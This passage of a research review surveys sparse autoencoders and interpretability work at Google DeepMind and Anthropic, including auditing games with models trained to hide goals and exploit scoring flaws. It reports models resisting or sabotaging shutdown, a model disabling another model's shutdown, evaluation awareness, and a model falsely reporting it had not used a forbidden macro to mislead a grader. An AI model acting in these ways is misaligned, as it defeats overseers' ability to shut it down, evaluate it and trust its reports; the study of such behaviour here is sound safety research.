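The dense probes were nearly perfect, with an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and above 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. The best single latent could not fit even the training data. According to the team's summary, SAE probes with about 20 latents fitted the training data and handled similar prompts well, but did distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. In the detailed results, however, five or more latents largely closed the gap with the dense probes, although a small one generally remained.

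The SAEs may have performed worse than the dense probe partly because of their training data. Google DeepMind had trained the original SAEs on ordinary documents formatted as user prompts, with no replies from the model. Further training on real chat data closed about half the gap, and training new SAEs from scratch on chat data did no better.

The team also trained linear probes on the SAEs' reconstructions to see what information the SAEs had lost. On the training prompts, these probes scored only about 0.001 below probes trained on the original activations. On unfamiliar prompts, they scored 0.048 lower with the original SAEs and 0.039 lower with the chat-trained ones. The reconstructions were therefore missing some of the information a detector needs to generalise.

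The study is weaker evidence against SAEs than it first appears. The dense probe scored 0.999, so an SAE could at best match it. The team had also used its SAEs to find and remove flaws in the training data, which helped the dense probe too. The SAEs may have done worse because they failed to learn the right concepts, or because harmful intent is not a simple combination of a few concepts. In hindsight, the team was unsure that even a perfect SAE should have beaten the dense probe.

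Smith and colleagues found the result disheartening but not sufficient on its own to justify a change of direction. They were concerned by the pattern across studies, citing the work on probing, steering and unlearning described above and a finding by Apollo Research, a safety research organisation, that linear probes also beat SAEs at detecting deception. They reasoned that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find tasks where they outperform other methods.

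Some results from 2025 favoured SAEs. Gallifant and colleagues reported that classifiers built on SAE latents beat ordinary ones on safety-related datasets, though only against probes that saw a single token. Later that year Nguyen and colleagues, in work by Goodfire for the Japanese company Rakuten, reported that SAE-based classifiers trained on synthetic messages did well at detecting personal information in real ones. Such a report is to be expected if funding influences results, but it also describes the kind of practical use that sceptics had been asking for.

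### Finding what nobody was looking for

All three large tests began with a labelled concept. A commenter on *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* argued, much as Marks did, that even an ideal SAE might lose to a dense probe on such a test. A task such as judging whether one sentence follows from another may depend on many small concepts, and a dense probe can combine them all while an SAE probe may use only a few. A respondent conceded that the results matter little to anyone who wants to use SAEs only for discovery.

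The best-documented discoveries concern flaws in datasets. Smith and colleagues looked for the latents that best separated their harmful prompts from their harmless ones and found one that responded to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a detector could have scored well by looking for punctuation. The team doubted that they would have noticed this with linear probes alone. Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw in a dataset of human and AI-written texts, where the AI texts more often ended in a full stop.

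However, they could reproduce that finding without an SAE by running an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and seeing where it responded most strongly. They still considered SAEs much more convenient for this. An ordinary probe also shows only the strongest pattern in the data, so it might miss a flaw that ranks second or third.

The most striking positive result came from an auditing game that Marks and colleagues published in March 2025, the same month as Google DeepMind's study. They trained a model to exploit flaws in the automatic scoring system used in its training and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model, and SAEs were among the tools that helped uncover its hidden goal.

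Two details count against giving SAEs all the credit. Researchers had trained the SAE in that game on the documents that described the flaws. They could also learn about the flaws without examining the model's internals. When they had the model continue a third-person text about "the assistant", 11.4% of samples contained information about the flaws.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, built a similar model that resisted such tricks. They examined it with a ready-made SAE that had not been trained on the documents. One of the 20 most active latents responded whenever the model exploited a flaw, for example by adding needless decimal places or recommending films. It also responded to chemistry and other technical text. Because they did not run a new game, they could not tell whether an investigator who did not already know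 the answer would have recognised the latent's significance.

In a larger test in February 2026, SAEs gave little help in uncovering hidden behaviours in any type of model. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each to hide one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses per attempt. It succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary conversation alone and in 58.0% with the best tool, in which a helper model wrote many varied openings for the suspect model to continue.

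This is the most direct evidence against SAEs as a means of discovery, but it comes from testing an SAE with a particular agent. The agent saw latents from only 50 generic prompts, and agents in the study often ignored or misread useful evidence from their tools. An experienced person who could choose the prompts might do better.

### Whether latents are the model's own concepts

Discovery also depends on whether a latent represents what it appears to represent. In September 2024 Chanin and colleagues described feature absorption, in which a latent for a general property fails to activate on cases that a more specific latent already covers. For instance, a latent for words beginning with A might stay inactive on "Asia" because another latent already represents Asia. Anyone who relied on the general latent would unknowingly miss those cases.

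Bussmann and colleagues introduced Matryoshka SAEs that December, partly in response. The design trains nested dictionaries together, so the smallest has to rebuild the activations on its own with general latents while the larger ones add detail. Smith and colleagues thought it had made substantial progress on absorption and called it an optimistic sign. But it was also one of the eight designs that showed no significant improvement in probing.

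In January 2025 Heap and colleagues raised a more basic doubt about SAEs when they found that, in several settings, latents from SAEs trained on language models with random weights scored about as well for interpretability as latents from trained models.

Korznikov and colleagues extended this criticism in February 2026. They first built artificial activations from 3,200 known concepts in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and the correct level of sparsity. In the more realistic version, the most common concepts could be thousands of times more frequent than the rarest. All four SAE designs reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data, but three of them, including Matryoshka, recovered only 7–9% of the concepts, nearly all of them common ones. TopK recovered 43%. When all concepts were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and the other three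 recovered almost none.

The claim that SAEs recover 9% of the true features therefore needs qualification. TopK's success may also be fragile, because the experiment supplied the correct number of active concepts, which nobody knows for a real model. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) describes another synthetic experiment, in which TopK's recovery fell from 98.4% to 23.4% when it could use 50 latents at a time instead of 20.

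For real activations, where no one knows the true concepts, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with deliberately handicapped ones. In one version, each latent's direction had to stay close to a random starting direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8). With 73,728 latents in 2,304 dimensions, the chance that any of them can reach the direction of a given concept is at most

73,728 × exp(−2,304 × 0.8² / 2) ≈ 5 × 10⁻³¹⁶

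The handicapped SAEs still scored nearly as well as ordinary ones. The best of them reached 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for ordinary SAEs, and 0.69 against 0.72 for probing with a single latent. In a test of changing one fact about a city while leaving its other facts alone, the handicapped SAEs scored 0.73 and the ordinary ones 0.72.

Despite these near-ties, ordinary trained SAEs were significantly better than random ones over repeated runs in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing facts. An SAE with random directions can also still learn when each latent should activate, which may be most of what the interpretability score measures. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the activation patterns at random instead, only about 30% of latents in one design scored above 0.7. They present the study as a criticism of the standard tests, not as a verdict on SAEs. That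 criticism applies to favourable and unfavourable results alike, since a benchmark that barely distinguishes a trained SAE from a half-random one provides little evidence of whether a new design is an improvement.

### Evaluations from the second half of 2026

Research on SAEs continued to produce mixed results. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (July 2026) introduced a new variant and included a small trial on 113 labelled tasks. Five-latent probes had an AUC 0.004 lower with the new variant than with a standard SAE of nearly the same sparsity and reconstruction error. The difference is tiny, but its 95% interval lies entirely below zero.

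In October, *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) added a different kind of evidence for the complaint about benchmarks. One SAE on Gemma 2 2B had a single-latent probing score of 0.805 when trained on 500 million tokens, 0.797 with a tenth of that data, and 0.756 with a hundredth. The paper argues that good scores do not guarantee that another training run would find the same features. However, the SAEs in this comparison had more than 1,200 latents active per token, so they were far less sparse than the ones most researchers try to interpret.

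*Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026), a favourable study from the same month, did include a random control. It used latents to match equivalent entries across collections, giving rare latents more weight. On biomedical vocabularies, the SAE beat a random dictionary with the same sparsity and weighting by 0.10 to 0.13, on a scale where 1 means that the right match always comes first and ½ that it always comes second. The trained latents clearly contained something that the random ones did not, but latents can do well on this task by providing a good shared vocabulary, without being the model's own concepts.

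Lamsiyah and colleagues reviewed 138 SAE studies that October and attributed much of the disagreement to differences in goals, rival methods and access to labels. In one benchmark of steering a model towards a chosen language, for example, a direction taken straight from the activations scored 84.5, while its SAE counterpart scored 42.3. The two acted on different layers, so the SAE may not be the whole cause of the gap. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend starting with a well-tuned probe when the target is known, or with a direct steering vector if the aim is control. They see a stronger case for SAEs when researchers want one reusable vocabulary for exploring many questions.

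### What a well-informed researcher could have believed

The order of publication matters for judging the teams' decisions, so the table lists the main results by date.

| Date | Result | Bearing on SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Farrell and colleagues on unlearning | Mostly unfavourable |
| October 2024 | Anthropic on detecting biology misuse | Slightly favourable |
| December 2024 | Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption | Favourable |
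| January 2025 | Wu and colleagues on steering and detection | Unfavourable |
| February 2025 | Kantamneni and colleagues on probing | Unfavourable |
| March 2025 | Smith and colleagues on harmful intent | Unfavourable, except for checking data |
| March 2025 | Marks and colleagues on a hidden goal | Favourable for discovery |
| Late 2025 | Nguyen and colleagues on personal information | Favourable |
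| February 2026 | *AuditBench* on hidden behaviours | Unfavourable for discovery |
| February 2026 | Korznikov and colleagues on random baselines | Unfavourable, mainly to the benchmarks |
| October 2026 | Matching entries across collections | Favourable |

By the end of March 2025, a well-informed researcher had good reason to think that SAEs were a poor choice for detecting or steering known concepts, and that a year of better designs had not helped much. Whether SAEs were useful for discovery was still an open question, and the auditing game was encouraging. It was therefore reasonable to give up on SAEs as detectors, but there was much less reason to give up on them for finding the unexpected. A team that abandoned SAEs before 2025 would have been acting on theory, a few small tests or its own unpublished results.

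Little in the published record changed between then and late 2025. The negative results on known concepts still stood, Nguyen and colleagues had reported an exception, and the replication of the auditing game would soon suggest that even a ready-made SAE could contain a useful clue. A researcher who still had confidence in SAEs after the spring had no obvious new reason to abandon them by winter.

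By late 2026 the case against SAEs had broadened. They had done badly in the largest test of their use for discovery, and the usual evidence that latents match a model's concepts had come to look much weaker. Researchers could still reasonably use SAEs to explore a dataset or form a hypothesis, but they would want to confirm anything important by another method. Both studies that broadened the case date from February 2026, so they cannot have caused teams to change course in 2025 unless the teams knew the results long before publication.

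## Google DeepMind's turn to task-based research

Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved away from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in two steps. In March 2025 it cut back its research on improving SAEs because SAEs had done badly on practical tasks. In December 2025 it announced that it had also given up the goal of reverse-engineering whole networks, and it gave different reasons for that decision.

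### The March 2025 decision

By early 2025 the team had worked on SAEs for about a year without knowing whether the SAEs found the right concepts. Smith and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with something as hard as detecting deception, they should already make some task easier. The team tested this by comparing SAEs with linear probes on harmful requests, and the probes performed better.

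They wrote that this result was "not enough to pivot on" without the parallel negative results on probing, unlearning and steering. Two of those three studies were not fully independent of the team. Arthur Conmy, who co-wrote the March post, had also co-written the unlearning study, and the probing study had two authors from the team. The steering study had none. Any blind spot in how the team tested SAEs may therefore have affected the unlearning and probing studies as well.

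Smith and colleagues argued that the field's large investment in SAEs had made sense only if SAEs were going to transform the rest of interpretability, which they now thought unlikely. The few favourable results with proper comparisons mostly involved simple concepts in narrow settings. They were equally doubtful about transcoders. They still wanted to use SAEs to investigate puzzling failures, and they encouraged others to work on known defects of SAEs instead of trying to lower reconstruction error. The team planned to compare models with each other, study models deliberately trained to deceive, and interpret models that reason at length before answering.

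The team also said in the post that it was no longer sure a model has a definite set of true concepts for any method to find. If it doesn't, even a better SAE would not have achieved the original goal.

### The December 2025 statement

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team accepted that "in a strictly technical sense" it was giving up on complete reverse-engineering. One reason was that AI models now cheated on tasks and recognised when someone was testing them, behaviours that researchers had previously discussed mostly in theory. Researchers had also learned to train hidden goals into a model, so they could practise finding those goals and check their answers.

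The team's other reason was that full understanding still looked far away. SAEs left a large reconstruction error that showed no sign of disappearing. Larger SAEs kept finding new concepts in what smaller ones had missed, so the error was not just interference. When researchers disable part of a network, other parts may compensate, which makes the results hard to interpret. Newer models also use tools and write long chains of thought, which adds many steps to explain. But very incomplete understanding had proved useful, as when Anthropic used a simple steering vector to suppress evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

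Looking back, the team thought it had learned little about SAEs in the first half of 2024. It had measured progress by reconstruction error at a given sparsity, but nobody knew how low the error needed to be or what a slightly better score would make possible.

The December decision depends less on particular findings than the March one does. The team didn't need to test SAEs to see that models had become more interesting to study, and it wrote that its strongest argument was that the new approach seemed to have more impact. The team also wanted its research to be useful within about ten years, and gave extra weight to the next two to five in case artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, arrived that soon. It added that it would want quick feedback even if AGI were 20 years away.

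### How the new procedure works

A focused project starts with an explanation of how the work could help AGI turn out well. The researchers then choose an intermediate goal, which they call a North Star, and a proxy task that they can attempt on today's models. For example, if they want to know whether future models are safe, the North Star might be to stop models from behaving differently when they are being tested. The proxy task would then be to try to suppress this behavior in a current model that shows it.

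A proxy task is good if success on it would make the researchers more confident of reaching the North Star. It can still mislead them. For example, a lie detector that reacts only when a model writes "I should lie now" would do very well on a test full of such cases but miss a model that lies more carefully.

Once they have a task, the researchers first try the methods that take the least work. They change the prompt, read the chain of thought, add a steering vector or train a linear probe. They may also prefill the model's answer, writing its first words themselves to see how it continues. They turn to complicated methods, or invent new ones, only if these fail. The rule doesn't exclude SAEs, and how much work a method takes depends on what a laboratory already has. The researchers say a laboratory that already has trained transcoders should use them routinely.

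Researchers can also begin without a task, by exploring something likely to matter, such as real cases of deception by a deployed model. The team tries to find out within two weeks whether the exploration is productive. The researchers then look for a testable prediction that does not depend on interpretability's own concepts. Showing that a vector makes a model blackmail people more often counts for more than showing that a latent appears to represent evaluation awareness. If they find no such prediction, they move on or allow themselves one extension of fixed length.

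One of the team's examples is a project by two researchers it supervised, Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin. They compared a reasoning model with the base model it was trained from, and found that the two differed most at the start of certain sentences, especially those in which the reasoning model wrote "Wait" and reconsidered. The base model could continue quite well after "Wait", but it was bad at determining when to write it. To test this, they had the base model write the text and used the reasoning model only to signal when to backtrack. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

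### Why Gemini resisted shutdown

The team's main example of starting with simple methods is its investigation of a worrying result from Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems. Palisade had found that some models sabotaged the shutdown mechanism when they were about to be shut down in the middle of a task. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*, which appeared by August 2025, examines why Gemini 2.5 Pro did this.

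The model had to solve a series of maths problems, requesting each one with a command, and submit its answers at the end. The third problem came with a notice that the next request would shut the machine down, so a model that complied could not finish. The team counted Gemini as complying only if it made that request immediately. Trying to save its answers, or even looking through the files, counted as failure. Gemini's 7% compliance rate in the table therefore doesn't mean that it sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93% of episodes.

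| Version of the experiment (1,000 episodes each) | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| The prompt does not mention shutdown | 7% |
| The prompt warns that a shutdown may come and requires compliance | 84% |
| The prompt puts shutdown ahead of every other instruction | 100% |
| The prompt also tells Gemini that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| The shutdown comes after Gemini has submitted its answers | 100% |

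The team developed the third version after reading Gemini's chain of thought. Whenever Gemini failed to comply despite the warning, it had written that it needed to finish the task or save its progress. The failures seemed to come from ambiguity about which of two instructions took priority. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, over 500 episodes each.

The team concluded that this experiment offered little evidence of a survival drive, though it did not rule out a mild one. Gemini's output included speculation about whether the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle in a third of the failures without a warning and 89% of the failures with one.

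A commenter objected to describing Gemini's behaviour as confusion. In the commenter's view, Gemini had recognised that a shutdown would stop it from reaching its goal, which is the reasoning people worry about in more capable systems, and a firm instruction had only outweighed that reasoning. A member of the team replied that Gemini was reasoning about one particular task, and that the results could be explained without a more general drive. The commenter thought a general drive would consist of exactly this kind of reasoning, applied to one task after another.

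Later results do not settle whether conflicting instructions explain why models resist shutdown. In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Palisade described more than 100,000 trials on 13 models and agreed that the wording of the instructions made a large difference. But the models obeyed less often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, where developers usually put their most authoritative instructions. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) covered an experiment by researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz in which Gemini 3 Flash disabled another model's shutdown mechanism. The prompts had not stressed finishing a task, whereas a Google DeepMind team had found that Gemini's scheming to preserve itself almost vanished without such language. The two groups tested different situations, so both may be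 right, but conflicting instructions are unlikely to explain every case.

The team did not use SAEs or otherwise examine Gemini's activations. Such methods were resource-intensive for a model of that size, and the team stopped once it had found an answer through prompting. This is a good argument for trying less intensive methods first, but it also shows their risk, because the answer began with what Gemini wrote about its own reasons. The team tested that account by changing the prompt, but a model that concealed its motives could have misled them about where to look.

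### The denial of pressure from Google

The conclusion that Gemini was confused rather than hostile also suits Google, which sells Gemini. In its December statement, the team asked whether it was recommending pragmatic work because it needed to prove itself useful to Google. It answered no, saying that it had a lot of autonomy and that people outside the AI companies, including Stephen Casper, Buck Shlegeris and Jacob Steinhardt, had argued for much the same approach.

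The denial is reasonable evidence that nobody ordered the change, since the researchers would have known of an order. It is much weaker evidence against pressure through hiring and computing budgets, which they might not notice. Employees would also find it hard to publish the opposite answer. The second half of the reply is accurate, and outsiders can check it: Casper had called for practical tests of interpretability in early 2023. But the team took two years to act on that argument, so something else must explain the timing, and the disappointing results of early 2025 are an obvious candidate.

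Rohin Shah, who leads the larger AGI safety team to which the interpretability team belongs, may also have influenced the change. In its acknowledgements, the team thanked him for being right about many of these points well before it was. Shah had also suggested the shutdown investigation. He may have persuaded the team by argument alone, but he also had authority over it. According to *Rohin Shah on AGI Safety*, he has said the safety team often plans between three months and five years ahead. Three days after the December statement, Shah argued in an interview with Robert Wiblin that deciding what safety work to do was a smaller problem than carrying it out within the competing constraints of a frontier AI company.

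Some of the work had moved towards Google's products before either announcement. Shortly before the March decision, Google DeepMind's *The GDM AGI Safety+Alignment Team is Hiring* advertised jobs in a new group that would use models' internals to make them safer in production. The March post recommended linear probes as a way to monitor frontier models with little compute, and the company later used probes in Gemini to catch misuse. The interpretability team also contributed to the safety report on Gemini 3 Pro by searching transcripts from the model's training for odd behaviour. It found some awareness of being evaluated and what looked like frustration. In one transcript, Gemini wrote, "My trust in reality is fading."

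A safety motive would explain this work just as well as a commercial one, and the justification in the hiring notice was that the new group would help prevent existential risk.

The new procedure may also steer researchers towards their employer's products without any commercial pressure, because they are meant to choose problems that they are unusually well placed to solve. This team's main advantages include access to Gemini, its training data and Google's computers, so a sincere attempt to follow the procedure will often lead it to study Gemini. A university group following the same procedure would choose other problems. A difference between two institutions' choices is therefore poor evidence that commercial pressure caused it.

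### The publication rules

Google DeepMind also controls how much of this work outsiders see. In early April 2025, soon after the team's March decision, the Financial Times reported that the company had made it harder to publish research. The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) cites seven current and former scientists who said stricter vetting was meant to protect the company's lead in AI. *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) adds that researchers needed several approvals and that some papers faced a six-month embargo. According to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, the company had held back work that showed Google's models performing worse than others or that described weaknesses in OpenAI's models. All three articles draw on the same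 Financial Times story, so they count as one piece of evidence.

If the rules cover interpretability, the company may have released the negative results on SAEs more readily than any commercially useful ones. However, the team has since published unflattering findings about Gemini. In a 2026 update, Rajamanoharan and other team members reported that Gemini can take "undesired" actions even when it can tell it is being evaluated.

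### Gemma Scope 2 and the work of 2026

On 19 December 2025, less than three weeks after announcing its change of goal, the team released *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), one of the largest collections of SAEs ever made. It covers every layer of the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The company trained more than a trillion parameters and stored about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much as for the first Gemma Scope. The collection includes transcoders as well as SAEs, and a version of each SAE adapted to the chat models by further training, as the March study had recommended.

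The official announcement says that the tools will support "even more ambitious research". The team's own post, *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, is more restrained. It repeats that the team had given basic research on SAEs a lower priority, and says the team hopes the tools will be useful to others. The collection relies mainly on known designs, including Matryoshka training, so it is compatible with a decision to stop improving SAEs. It is harder to reconcile with SAEs having become a minor interest, because a project of this size takes months and much of the work probably fell within the year in which the team says it was changing direction.

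The release also counts somewhat against a simple commercial explanation. A team told to serve Google's products would be unlikely to spend so much on free tools for other researchers. Google does benefit if researchers choose Gemma over rival open models, but less directly than it would from a safer Gemini.

The team's 2026 updates are mostly about Gemini itself. In one of them, Engels and colleagues built simple AI agents that find differences in behaviour between two models. *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* describes an experiment on versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had completed only the first stage of training, on general text. The team gave them supervised fine-tuning, which is training on example responses, but skipped the reinforcement learning that normally follows. The resulting models performed very similarly to the finished products on tests of moral dilemmas,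 refusals and cheating. The team concluded that fine-tuning was a good place to intervene, and the next update was about filtering the examples. No outside group could have run this experiment, because it requires unreleased versions of Gemini and Google's own training data.

Other evidence suggests the same shift. By June 2026 Conmy, whose early work was in mechanistic interpretability, described his current work as training Gemini to be better aligned. Shah and Farquhar (2026) wrote in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that the wider safety team now concentrated more on "landing things in production".

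Nanda, who leads the interpretability team, continued to publish work on models' internals in 2026, partly outside the team's official work. One project, the R-lens, gives clearer readings of what a model represents in its earlier layers. Another, WorkspaceBench, uses 3,356 questions to test how well tools can translate a model's activations into text. Benchmarks of this kind measure what researchers can learn from a tool, which the team had failed to do for SAEs in early 2024.

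### What short-term tasks might miss

Some critics of the December statement thought the team had given up too much. Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the ambitious goal within days. A commenter on the post objected to choosing research by its expected impact, arguing that important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity and that nobody can say beforehand what they will be good for. Newton and Darwin, for example, could not have predicted how mechanics or evolution would change the world, especially if they had considered only plans that would work within ten years.

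The team conceded that this might be true. Its members disagreed about how much undirected research to do, and they wanted some of the field to keep doing it, but they claimed that interpretability already had too much of it because researchers enjoy it. They also described the two-week limit as a time to check progress, after which a researcher can try another approach to the same hard problem.

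This reply depends on a guess about what the rest of the field is doing, and the team admitted that it was hard to tell whether ambitious reverse-engineering was overcrowded. The team's own examples also partly support the commenter. Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando, whom the team supervised, were using SAEs to study why models make things up when they unexpectedly found latents that seemed to track whether the model knew anything about a person or thing. Changing these latents could make the model invent an answer or claim not to know something simple. The team counts this as a success for its method because the experiment confirmed the discovery, but the researchers had already made it through the kind of exploration that SAEs are good at.

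In another example, researchers on a supervised project at Anthropic explored for a month or two without a clear goal before they found a direction linked to a chatbot's usual persona. The DeepMind team accepted that setting a proxy task at the start might have produced nothing useful. It thought Anthropic's researchers could take more time because they had early access to new models and unusually good judgement about what to pursue.

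Another commenter worried that today's models are poor proxies for future ones. Prefilling works well now, but perhaps only because current models don't expect it. The commenter suggested training models to expect such tricks and then comparing methods on them. Someone defending the team replied that such models were acceptable for testing one narrow prediction, but preferred behaviour that had arisen in a real model wherever it was available. This matters for SAEs because comparing methods on models that don't expect these tricks favours prompting and prefilling, and methods that read activations may only prove useful once those stop working.

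## Anthropic's move from decomposing models to present-day safety work

Anthropic's interpretability team now concentrates on reading activations for immediate safety work, partly because Anthropic expects a model's answers and written reasoning to reveal less as models improve. On 3 December 2026 the team announced that its priorities had moved away from decomposing whole models. The change was gradual. In 2025 the team was still tracing how latents act on one another, though it had begun to use simpler tools in pre-release audits. In 2026 it introduced two methods that turn activations into words.

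### Circuit tracing and the goal for 2027

Researchers use circuit tracing to try to explain the steps a model takes to reach an answer. They substitute transcoders for the model's blocks of neurons, run a prompt, and calculate how much each active latent contributes to later latents and to the output. They discard the weak connections and draw the rest as an attribution graph. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei gives the example of a model naming the capital of the state containing Dallas. The latent for Dallas activates one for Texas, which combines with "capital" to activate one for Austin.

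Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay in April 2025, a month after Google DeepMind's team had cut back its research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). He wrote that Anthropic was "doubling down" on interpretability and wanted to use it to detect most problems in models reliably by 2027. By his estimates, researchers had so far mapped only a small part of a model. Anthropic had found over 30 million latents in Claude 3 Sonnet, but he thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, so the latents would cover at most 3% of them. Working by hand, researchers had found only a small number of circuits, and he expected a model to have millions.

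Numbers like these gave Anthropic a reason to doubt full decomposition, whether or not SAEs did worse than linear probes. Amodei was still willing to bet that interpretability would work like a medical scan for AI within 5 to 10 years. A scan can find most problems without a complete account of the network, so the team could give up on that account and still pursue the 2027 goal.

Dictionary methods stayed in use through 2025. In November Anthropic published notes on why Claude 3.5 Haiku gives wrong answers to people who state a harmful purpose. The model answered all 129 two-option questions correctly when nobody mentioned harm, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when a harmful purpose was added. The researchers used latents from a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that covers several layers with one dictionary. Latents for harm and for refusal interacted to draw the model's attention away from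 the correct option, and suppressing a single refusal latent brought accuracy back to 93%. SAE researchers had promised this kind of result, a specific mechanism confirmed by an intervention, but it explains only one quirk of an older model.

### The Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit

Before Anthropic releases a model, it tests for misalignment, meaning harmful behaviour that the developers did not intend, and publishes the results in a system card. When it tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the measured rate of misalignment unexpectedly fell to 0%, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. But the model could often tell it was being tested, and might have behaved well only for that reason. When Lindsey's team used a simple steering vector to suppress this awareness, the rate rose to about 8%.

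The experiment showed that Anthropic could not simply accept the 0% result. But the 8% does not estimate how often Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves in ordinary use, because the tests were designed to elicit misbehaviour and changing a model's activations can disrupt its behaviour in other ways too.

A steering vector also takes only a few pairs of prompts to make, whereas Anthropic had trained its first SAEs on billions of saved activations. An audit has to be finished in time for the model's release, which favours tools that need little preparation.

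Nanda said this case was among those that most influenced Google DeepMind's new approach. If either team was imitating the other in 2025, Google DeepMind was probably following Anthropic's practice, because Anthropic did not announce a change of priorities until a year later.

### How natural language autoencoders work

In May 2026 Anthropic introduced a method that has the same training goal as an SAE but uses sentences instead of a dictionary. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes two language models trained together. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation vector in place of one token in its prompt and writes a description of it. The second, the reconstructor, is trained to rebuild the vector from that description alone. If the rebuilt vector is close to the original, the description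 must have contained much of the original's information.

Both models start as copies of the model under study, although the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that the activations come from. For an activation vector *h* and a rebuilt vector *ĥ*, training reduces the average of

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖²

The reconstructor learns this by ordinary regression. The verbalizer can't, because its output is a string of separate words and there is no way to adjust a word slightly. It learns by reinforcement learning instead, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller loss. The team measures success by the fraction of variance explained:

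FVE = 1 − (average loss) / (average loss from always guessing the mean activation)

At an FVE of 0.7, for example, the remaining error is 30% of what that crude guess would give.

Untrained copies wrote nonsense because a language model has never received its own middle-layer activations as input. The team therefore first trained both models on summaries of text written by Claude Opus 4.5, which gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raised the FVE to between 0.6 and 0.8.

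The loss doesn't reward descriptions for being true or even readable, so the two models could in principle have developed a private code. To check, the team paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, which suggests that most of the information is in the plain meaning of the words.

Like SAEs, natural language autoencoders (NLAs) do not require anyone to say in advance what to look for. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that SAE dictionaries have unpredictable gaps and that someone has to work out what each latent means. NLAs are meant to avoid both problems. Subhash Kantamneni, one of the paper's three joint first authors, had co-led the 2025 probing study. So at least one person who had produced the evidence against SAEs went on to help build Anthropic's alternative, as we would expect if the shared-evidence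 explanation were right.

### What the audits found

The team used NLAs in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one conversation that ended with a reply in Russian, the NLA descriptions referred to Russian well before the user mentioned vodka, the most obvious cue. The model seemed to be treating the user as a native Russian speaker. The researchers suspected faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

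In another test, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum and a calculator rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had already worked out the answer and was relying on its own result. The descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive anyone.

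They then checked this account with an attribution graph built from SAE latents, which showed that the model relied more on its own answer than on the calculator's. In this workflow, researchers use an NLA to generate a hypothesis and the older, slower tools to test it. By May 2026, Anthropic was still using SAEs in its audits, but in a supporting role.

A more worrying case came from the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, a later model. The model used a macro in a piece of code despite instructions not to, then added a line stating that it hadn't. Its written output did not mention a grader, but the NLA descriptions did, and they characterized the added line as a way to mislead the grader.

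Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried to measure evaluation awareness that a model does not voice. They took 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as showing awareness if at least one description referred to a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of awareness in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive actions while coding, although the model never mentioned any suspicion. The figure was 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding benchmark, and under 1% for real conversations on Claude.ai. The rate exceeded 5% on ten of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never voiced any awareness.

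Nobody can directly observe what a model believes about its situation, so the team tested whether the measure rose and fell as expected. Adding a steering vector for evaluation awareness raised the measure on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting the vector lowered it. Rewriting the prompts to look more realistic did not raise the measure on any of 11 evaluations, though several of the decreases were within the noise.

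The measure therefore responds to something real, but its percentages depend on an arbitrary rule and would have been lower with 20 tokens per transcript instead of 50. In the blackmail test, it found less awareness than the model had openly expressed, partly because the 50 tokens usually missed the relevant passage. The team also acknowledges that a linear probe, or asking the model afterwards, might detect the same thing. SAEs had done badly in comparisons with such methods, so these results don't yet show that NLAs are worth the extra effort.

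### NLAs and SAEs in the auditing game

A more direct comparison with SAEs reused the auditing game of March 2025, in which investigators had to discover why a model behaved oddly. This time the investigator was an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The target was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that had learned about 52 supposed flaws in the systems that score AI answers from fabricated documents. Further training had taught it to exploit most of these flaws, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide why it did so.

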